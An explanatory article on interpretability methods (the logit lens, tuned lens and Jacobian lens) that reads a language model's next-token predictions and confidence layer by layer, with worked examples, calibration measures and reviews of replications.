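# How a language model's confidence in its next token forms across layers

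## Reading a model's next-token prediction at every layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a 2017 design that computes the prediction in a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from 2026, has 93. Only the last layer feeds the output step, but the state after any earlier layer has the same shape as the final one. A researcher can therefore pass an earlier state through the output step and see which tokens are the most likely.

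Doing this at every layer yields a series of provisional predictions for the same next token. The series shows where the eventual answer first takes the lead and how its probability changes afterwards, which can continue for many layers. If the answer is already settled halfway up, the model could stop there and skip the remaining layers. If an early layer has the right answer and the last layer a wrong one, the series might reveal the error.

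Confidence here means how concentrated a next-token distribution is. It is different from the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "I'm fairly sure", which may not match its probabilities.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models, reports that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then modifies in turn.

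Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and it can never look ahead. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the sequence: the attention block computes an output and adds it to the vector, then the MLP block reads the result and adds an output of its own. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds, then

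$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell .$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, a name from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all layers read from and write to. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer cancels it.

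After the last layer come three more operations. A normalization step brings the vector to a standard scale. In the older variant, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift; many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Next, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. The softmax function finally converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

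$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling every logit makes the distribution sharper without changing the tokens' ranking.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. A transformer makes a prediction at every position of its input, including those where the input already contains the next token, so a single run over a paragraph produces hundreds of predictions.

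### The logit lens

Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers contribute. Written out for a model with $L$ layers, the output logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}\!\left( h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k \right).$$

Now set the sum to zero. What remains is the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

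A softmax turns these logits into a distribution over the vocabulary, as it does at the model's output. At $\ell = L$ nothing is dropped, so the lens returns the model's actual prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the method this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and call the series of distributions from successive layers the prediction trajectory. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*.

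The logit lens uses the model's own normalization and unembedding, so it needs no training and little compute. It assumes that intermediate states encode information in the same form as the final state. This assumption fails badly for some model families, so Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

People usually describe a lens reading as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this description, which is accurate as long as one remembers that the computation continues. Later layers receive the whole vector, not the decoded token, which is only a partial summary of it. The review also points out that the lens by itself is correlational, so it does not test what role a decoded token plays in the computation.

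At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one participant looked for gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B by typing a list of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot" and a blank. Several intermediate states ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Finding out whether "steward" influenced the final choice would require experiments that change the internal state and observe the output.

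### Measures of a prediction

A distribution over 50,000 tokens is too large to read directly, so researchers reduce it to a few numbers. They usually display the results in a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell shows the top token, and its colour represents one of these numbers.

The top probability is the probability of the highest-ranked token. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

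$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. For GPT-2 that maximum is about 10.8 nats. Entropy usually falls as the top token's probability rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when one other token has the rest and about 4.1 nats when a thousand tokens share it equally.

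Two further measures compare a layer with the model's own final output. One is the rank, at that layer, of the token that ends up on top; a token can sit in third place for many layers before it wins, and a display of top tokens alone would hide this. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the layer's distribution $p_\ell$ from the final distribution $p_L$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_i p_{L,i} \ln \frac{p_{L,i}}{p_{\ell,i}} .$$

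It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as the layer gives less probability to tokens that have high probability in the final output. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

None of these measures takes into account whether a prediction is correct. A model can be confident and wrong, and a layer can agree perfectly with a final answer that is false. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual definition, in which a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $c$, a fraction $c$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $c$ are correct. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

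Nobody can check this for every value of $c$ separately, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, therefore sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by top probability, compares average accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr| .$$

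In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates the expected calibration error for nine invented animal classifications, grouped by confidence into five bins. The top bin holds three predictions with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83, of which two are right. Their average confidence is 0.87 and their accuracy is 0.67, and the gap of 0.20 is weighted by 3/9 because the bin holds three of the nine predictions. Adding the weighted gaps from the other bins gives an error of 0.104. Sorting the same predictions into ten bins raises the error to about 0.18, even though nothing about the model has changed.

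ECE can also be zero for a useless model. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and the classifier answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but it cannot tell which pictures show cats. A comparison of two layers' calibration should therefore also include their accuracy.

### A worked example with three tokens

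Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary (Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne) has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and the logit lens gives the following logits at an early layer, a middle layer and the final layer.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne) | 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 3.0, 6.0, 0.0 |
| Probability of Sydney | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
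| Probability of Canberra | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Probability of Melbourne | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Rank of Canberra | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the final distribution (nats) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0 |

At the early layer the distribution is almost flat. Its entropy of 1.10 nats is close to the maximum for three tokens, so Sydney's lead means little. From the middle layer on, Canberra is the top token. If these were the only layers, the middle one would be the prediction depth, the layer after which the top token no longer changes.

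After Canberra takes the lead at the middle layer, its probability climbs from 0.57 to 0.95, and about three quarters of the total fall in entropy occurs. The middle layer therefore already gives the model's final answer, but its probability is a very different measure of how much to rely on that answer than the final layer's. Finding out which probability is closer to the truth would take data on many such questions. For example, if the model gets 80% of comparable questions right, 0.57 is too low and 0.95 is too high.

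Sydney's logit rises from 2.0 to 3.0 between the middle and final layers, but its probability falls from 0.35 to 0.05 because Canberra's logit rises by more. The gap between the two logits grows from 0.5 to 3.0, which increases the odds of Canberra over Sydney from about 1.6 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A layer could also raise confidence without favouring any particular token. For example, doubling all three middle-layer logits would raise Canberra's probability to 0.72.

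Real models show the same separation. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, ran the lens on a 12-layer GPT-2 as it processed a sentence about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. After "figure", the top token is "in" from an early layer on, and after "field" it is "of". Both predictions stay the same in later layers while their probabilities climb to nearly 100%. These words are easy to predict. After "artificial", where many continuations are possible, the model also predicts "intelligence", but with a low probability.

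### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the method on the largest GPT-2, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced its successor, GPT-3. The general pattern ran from nonsense in some of the very early layers, through shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), to better guesses, though one or another of these phases was sometimes missing. Somewhere around the middle the model usually had a fairly good idea of the next token, and later layers refined it. The final top token was often among the leading candidates well before it reached first place.

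The individual cells are more informative than the summary. After "an aut", early layers predicted "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later ones converged on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the prediction started as "million" and ended as a comma, but the right continuation was "billion". The rank and KL plots in the post would not reveal this error, because they measure agreement with the model's final output, not with the text.

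The post soon needed revision on one point, nostalgebraist's conclusion that the model throws its input away immediately. The conclusion was based on KL divergence. By that measure, the state after the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input token. Commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance and suggested measuring from the input as well. The jump after the first layer was still there when measured that way, but it was much smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, well above where chance would put them.

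That remainder may help to explain the oddest case in the post. The prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it up to "say", so the obvious next word is "plasma". GPT-2 predicts it correctly, but under the lens "plasma" ranks very low through nearly the whole network and rises to the top only in the last few layers. A person would find this prediction easy because it only requires copying. nostalgebraist found that the first "plasma" kept an unusually high rank at its own position, and guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can use them. That guess doesn't explain why the equally unusual pieces of "GPT" were not preserved, and the post offers no other explanation.

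Copied words can also appear late in other prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in induction tasks, where the model must continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the lens can show a flat distribution through the early and middle layers and a definite prediction only in the last few. A flat distribution in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, which may be in a form or at a position that the lens does not pick up.

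GPT-2 is small and old, but researchers have since applied the logit lens to many newer models. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied it to five model families with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen, Phi and Llama. Their prompts were short family stories that end in a gap for a word such as "grandson". In every model, family words became readable with very high probability at around two thirds of the depth, somewhat later than the "middle" described in the 2020 post. Entropy fell as expected but rose again in the final layers, so the three-token example, in which the prediction sharpens steadily, is a simplification. Curth and colleagues chose the plain logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what it would become after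 further processing.

### Why residual connections make this possible

The lens is not guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist imagines a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and the next layer accounts for the rotation. The rotations lose no information and the output is identical. But multiplying an intermediate state by the unembedding matrix would give gibberish, because only the last layer would use coordinates that match the matrix.

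Residual connections make such a network unlikely, because each transformer layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. To rotate everything, a layer would have to write an update that cancels the old content and adds the rotated version, whereas it can keep the content as it is by writing nothing. By default, then, a direction that represents "Canberra" at layer 20 still represents it at layer 40, and if that direction points towards the token's row in the unembedding matrix at the final layer, it also does so in the middle layers.

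A second reason is that most transformers are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the penalty than many small changes with the same total. For example, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 altogether. This favours spreading changes over many layers, which would explain why predictions drift gradually towards the final answer. As the post acknowledges, it does not explain the sudden change after the first layer.

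Both arguments are about tendencies. Sharing coordinates across layers is useful, but a layer doesn't have to write information in the direction of an output token before that information is needed for the output. Belrose and colleagues found that the way models represent features does drift from layer to layer.

Some of the newest models have also changed the residual path itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer in which several parallel streams take the place of the single one. With the streams stacked in a matrix $X_\ell$, the state before layer $\ell$, the update is

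$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell \, \mathcal{F}_\ell (A_\ell X_\ell).$$

Here $A_\ell$ blends the streams into one input for the layer, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output back over the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with each other. In the ordinary transformer, $B_\ell$ is the number 1. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) works around this by applying the lens to each stream separately. It found that the mixing matrices were close to the identity in some layers, so the streams ran almost independently, while other layers mixed all of them. The same paper cites earlier work in which some streams strongly influenced the output and others with similar contents hardly did, so the lens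 could give a clear reading from a stream that barely affects the output.

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 uses "attention residuals", which connect layers across the depth of the network and weight each contribution by an attention score. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind Kimi, describes this as selective retrieval across depth in place of uniform accumulation (Kimi, 2026). The logit lens decodes a plain running sum of layer outputs, leaving out the layers that come later. To use it on a model that reweights its earlier layers as it goes, researchers must first choose which combination of those layers to decode.

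## How far the intermediate readings can be trusted

The logit lens can fail even on models with one ordinary residual stream. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and could extract nothing useful. Running the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it helped a little. Belrose and colleagues applied this extended version to GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage from the abstract of the 2017 transformer paper, and the top tokens made no sense before layer 21. They found similar failures in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta.

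The lens fails on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers, its top token is often the input token, which the model has just read, instead of a guess at the next one. In a small version of BLOOM, the input token gets a very high probability at many layers. The residual stream starts out as the input token's vector, so the lens is presumably picking up what is left of it. These readings are easy to mistake for confident predictions of the next token because they have a high top probability and low entropy.

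### Bias towards certain tokens

Where the readings do make sense, they can still favour some tokens regardless of the text. Let $\bar p_\ell(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ under the lens at layer $\ell$, averaged over all positions in a large body of text, and let $\bar p_L(v)$ be the same average for the model's real output. An unbiased lens could be wrong at individual positions, but it would give each token the same average probability as the model does. Belrose and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal as a KL divergence:

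$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_L \,\|\, \bar p_\ell).$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution over tokens diverges from the model's average final distribution by around 4 to 5 bits (KL divergence) at most layers. At 4 bits, on a geometric average, the lens gives the tokens that the model outputs a sixteenth of the probability they have in the final distribution, and at 5 bits a thirty-second. By comparison, the average final distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

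A bias of this size makes it risky to read a prediction trajectory as a belief that changes with the evidence. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction others can predict, since they could then profit by betting against the agent. Suppose the lens gives commas an average probability of 0.5% at layer 10 and the model's output gives them 5%. Commas will then gain probability between layer 10 and the output in most texts. If a comma rises from 0.5% to 5% at one position, the rise may reflect only the fading of the bias rather than anything the later layers computed about that text.

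### Why earlier states differ from the final one

Logit lens readings can be unreliable partly because the lens sets the later layers' contributions to zero, although they need not average out to zero. If the last ten layers add roughly the same vector whatever the text, the model can come to depend on that vector, and the unembedding was trained only on states that include it.

Another cause is that a few entries of the residual stream, known as outlier or "rogue" dimensions, vary far more than the rest and are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. An outlier could distort confidence through the normalization step. For example, a vector of 1,000 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a standard deviation of 1. Changing one entry to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, and normalization then shrinks all the other entries by that factor.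 If the unembedding ignores the outlier, the gaps between logits shrink as well, and odds of 20 to 1 between two tokens fall to about 2.5 to 1, even though the other 999 entries still favour the same token.

Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which measure how strongly each pair of entries varies together across tokens. With Pythia 12B's two outliers removed, these matrices grow steadily less alike as the distance between layers increases. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. This is a mild version of the rotating network that nostalgebraist imagined. The information may all be present at layer 10, but in coordinates that the unembedding decodes with some error.

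### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these effects. Its first ingredient is a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which takes the place of the zero and can stand in for the average contribution of the later layers:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The second is a learned matrix $A_\ell$. It can rotate, stretch and mix the entries of the state, and so convert the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer:

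$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. They keep the unembedding unchanged, which reduces the number of learned values. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for one layer would have about 80 million. When they tried training new unembeddings, these needed more data and often gave worse predictions.

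During training the model is frozen, and only the translators change. Each matrix starts as the identity, so that the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, training then reduces the average KL divergence from the model's final output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_L \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\right) \right].$$

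The translators are trained to match the model's own output distribution, not the true next token. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If the translators were trained on true answers, one might learn that "Canberra" often follows mentions of Australia and capitals, and the lens would then show knowledge that came from its own training rather than from the model. Training on the model's output does not reward a translator for learning anything the model hasn't.

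Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its bias was much lower than the logit lens's, as was its perplexity, which is higher when a lens gives the true next token less probability. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss in performance. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), which supports drift as the explanation for the logit lens's errors. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The tuned lens also allowed the researchers to study how false examples in a prompt mislead BLOOM and GPT-Neo, extending earlier work on other models.

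### Tests of what the lens relies on

A lens might match the output by using features that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues therefore asked whether the directions in the residual stream that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output the most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could create a state unlike any that the model normally meets. The influence of a direction $v$ on an output function $f$ is the average change that its removal causes, where $r(h,v)$ is the state without it:

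$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h,v)) \right) \right].$$

Next they removed the same directions from the model's states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. But even directions that barely influenced the lens had some effect on the model, so the lens leaves out part of what later layers use.

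The lens and the model could still depend on the same direction and react to it in opposite ways. A second test, on Pythia 160M, checks for this. Belrose and colleagues took the part of a state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the corresponding part from another, randomly chosen text. They recorded how the replacement changed the lens's log-probabilities (the stimulus $S$) and the model's final log-probabilities (the response $R$), and calculated

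$$\text{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\langle S, R \rangle_w}{\|S\|_w \, \|R\|_w}.$$

The weights $w$ come from the model's original output, so unlikely tokens count for little. The similarity is 1 when the two changes are proportional. For example, a replacement that makes "dog" more likely under the lens should also make it more likely in the output. The changes agreed better at later layers, which have less processing ahead of them. The tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens at every layer.

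These results show that the tuned lens reads features that affect the output, but not whether the model has already combined those features into the token the lens displays.

### Computation added by the translator

To answer a question about the colour of Mars that describes the planet without naming it, a model has to identify Mars and then recall its colour. At some layer, the state might represent Mars and, separately, the fact that the question asks for a colour. A translator could then raise the logits of all words associated with Mars because of the first feature, and those of all colour words because of the second. "Red" would get both increases and end up with the highest logit, although the model had not yet combined the two features. Training a translator to match the final output encourages such shortcuts.

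Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company, Anthropic. On a prompt that requires several steps, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the lens they propose showed "color", then "Mars", and then "red". On other prompts, too, the tuned lens went directly to the eventual output, though intermediate words such as "Mars" sometimes appeared at lower ranks, displaced by the answer.

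They also found that the learned matrix has almost no effect in the first third of the network. With the constant vector removed, the tuned lens gives nearly the same readings there as the logit lens, so its advantage comes almost entirely from that vector, which is identical for every input. Much of this correction probably fixes the bias in average token frequencies described above. An early tuned-lens distribution can therefore look much closer to the final output than a logit-lens one without containing more information about the particular text.

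*Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, rejects the tuned lens for a similar reason. The study looks for intermediate values, but the tuned lens tends towards the eventual output. The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help to explain closed ones, found no sign that replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens significantly affected its results, though this was an exploratory check with 100 prompts and one training run.

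The objection limits what a tuned-lens reading can show. If "red" leads at 38% depth, a simple map can already predict the final answer from the state, which is useful for stopping early. But the model may still need the next twenty layers to produce the answer itself. Estimates of when a prediction settles can therefore be too early with the tuned lens, and too late with a logit lens that cannot read the middle layers.

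### How a lens differs from a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal states. It has its own output categories, whereas a lens always produces a distribution over the model's vocabulary. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes probes, which test one state for a chosen property, from lenses, which follow the prediction through the network. The tuned lens is also built as a probe, but it uses the model's own unembedding and is trained to match the model's own output.

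The choice of target makes the largest difference when the model is wrong. In the Sydney example, a perfect tuned lens would show "Sydney" in the last layers, because that is what the model outputs. A probe trained on correct answers might show "Canberra" at the same layers. The model may represent the right answer but fail to use it, or the probe may have learned the fact from its training examples or inferred it from clues. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but does not use.

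A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model "knows" something, and a lens's failure to show the right answer is weak evidence that it doesn't. For detecting errors, though, a probe trained on correctness has a clear advantage in principle. A tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's mistakes, so only changes in its predictions between layers can indicate an error. Belrose and colleagues used such changes to detect abnormal prompts. They argued for lenses over probes based on what the readings mean, but did not compare the two on the same task.

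### The Jacobian lens

The lens that Gurnee and colleagues propose, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has a different target from the other two. It is meant to show which words a state disposes the model to say, now or later in the text, on average over many contexts. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one number of the output per unit of a very small change in one number of the input. Here the input is the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over a thousand text samples, and apply the result before the usual output step:

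$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\!\left( W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) \right).$$

The connection with the logit lens follows from the sum that defines the residual stream. At a single position, the sensitivity of the final state to $h_\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_\ell} .$$

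The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$. The J-lens adds the average response of the later layers, including what attention carries to later positions.

The J-lens also avoids the tuned lens's reliance on correlations. States that represent Mars may often come before the output "red", so a translator trained to predict the output can learn to predict "red" from those states. The J-lens instead uses a Jacobian, which measures how the output changes when the Mars component alone grows slightly.

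The J-lens does not estimate the next token's probability, because it also covers future words. Of the three lenses, it agreed least with the model's actual next-token distribution, and through most of the network it did worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, but it means that the entropy or top probability of a J-lens reading does not measure the model's confidence in its next token.

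The J-lens can show content quite unlike the output. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. Gurnee and colleagues also prepared six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the input nor the output, and counted how often each lens ranked that step highly. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions with several steps of recall and large on arithmetic, multilingual prompts and poetry. The tuned lens came last, as expected, because it learned to predict the output and the test excludes the output.

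Interventions showed that the model uses some of these representations. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, gives the example of a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens shows "spider" partway through the network. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps along J-lens directions changed answers substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

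### Theory, reviews and replications

In Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the J-lens appears as an approximation to ordinary linear regression. If internal states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the regression slope for predicting the average of the present and future final states $y$ from the state $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

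On Qwen3-8B, an open model, the error of this approximation grew with distance from the output. Yan and colleagues give this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Gaussian assumption because transformer states contain extreme outliers. It adds that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. In their analysis, the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay steady over the following tokens and are similar in different contexts. A document's topic is a steady feature of this kind, but the type of the next word changes constantly, which would help explain why the J-lens predicts the next token so poorly. Their experiments used only toy models, including a two-layer transformer.

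Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research. The commentary by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, included a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which reproduced several of the findings with Jacobians from just 25 prompts. Nanda considered the swaps of intermediate steps especially convincing. In Anthropic's data, swapping the intermediate step worked much better in the middle layers than swapping the final answer, which would be surprising if "spider" were only an early trace of "eight". On some of the Qwen prompts, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. Nanda also noted that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens disappears when the J-lens covers only the current token, and he recommended using the J-lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

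An independent researcher reported a failed replication of the J-lens results on GPT-2 small and medium. The first test recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 made no difference. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-lens weakest on next-token prediction. The second test is more of a challenge to their findings, because the J-lens also did far worse when the researcher measured the probability of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats on the small model. Neither test checked for known intermediate steps, which GPT-2 may be too small to compute reliably.

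The GPT-2 experiments also show that the logit lens can overstate how well an early layer predicts the next token. Part of the output step favours common tokens regardless of the state, which improves a lens's average rank without any real prediction. When the researcher subtracted this part, the logit lens's median rank for the correct token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910.

Results on large open models suggest that the J-lens's advantage depends on the layer. *Reading Between the Dots* compared it with the logit lens on DeepSeek V3, using 244 correctly solved problems that required the model to work out two hidden numbers and give their sum. At the best combination of layer and position, the logit lens showed the first number in 78.7% of cases and the J-lens in 77.5%. For the second number, the figures were 57.8% and 59.8%. These readings come from around layer 50 of 60, where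 Gurnee and colleagues also found the two lenses converging. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that open models show no clear division into the early, middle and final bands that Anthropic describes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the late boundary after looking at the data.

### What a reading allows one to conclude

A lens reading shows what a particular lens can decode from the model's state at a given layer, for example that "spider" ranks first. Another lens may give a different token, or a different confidence, for the same state. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of decodability, without inferring causes. A token's absence is even weaker evidence, since according to *PatchLens*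 a model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

Testing whether the model uses "spider" requires an intervention, such as the swap with "ant". The correlation of 0.89 in Pythia 410M does not show whether the model uses an individual reading, because it describes the average influence of directions over a large sample of text. A successful swap is stronger evidence, particularly if swapping the final answer at the same layer has less effect.

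A logit-lens reading, even a gibberish one, is the output of a model cut short at that layer. A tuned-lens reading is the output of the same shortened model with a translator attached. Both can therefore be used to decide when to stop early, whether or not they show how the full model reaches its answer. The full model may still output a different token, because later layers can change which token ranks first.

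## How a prediction forms and when it settles

The top-ranked token can change several times before it settles at the prediction depth. If $\mathrm{top}_\ell$ is the most probable token at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, then

$$\text{prediction depth} = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{top}_{\ell'} = \mathrm{top}_L \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, and Belrose and colleagues applied it to language models. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses the name "saturation layer" and extends the definition to lower ranks. In one of its examples, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45, and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

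### Reaching the top, staying there and becoming likely

Suppose an eight-layer model completes "Today is a sunny". Its top token is "the" at layer 1, "day" at layer 2, "morning" at layer 3 and "day" from layer 4 onwards. The final token, "day", first reaches the top at layer 2, but the prediction depth is 4 because the top token stays the same from that layer on. The model becomes confident at layer 7, when the probability of "day" first exceeds 0.8. The final token always first reaches the top at or before the prediction depth. Its probability usually passes 0.8 after that depth, though a token could also pass 0.8, lose first place and regain it later.

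These layers can be far apart. Kongmanee measured the gap between first arrival and prediction depth on questions that a model had to answer from several documents. The gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of a long input. In that case, the correct token first ranked top at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle there.

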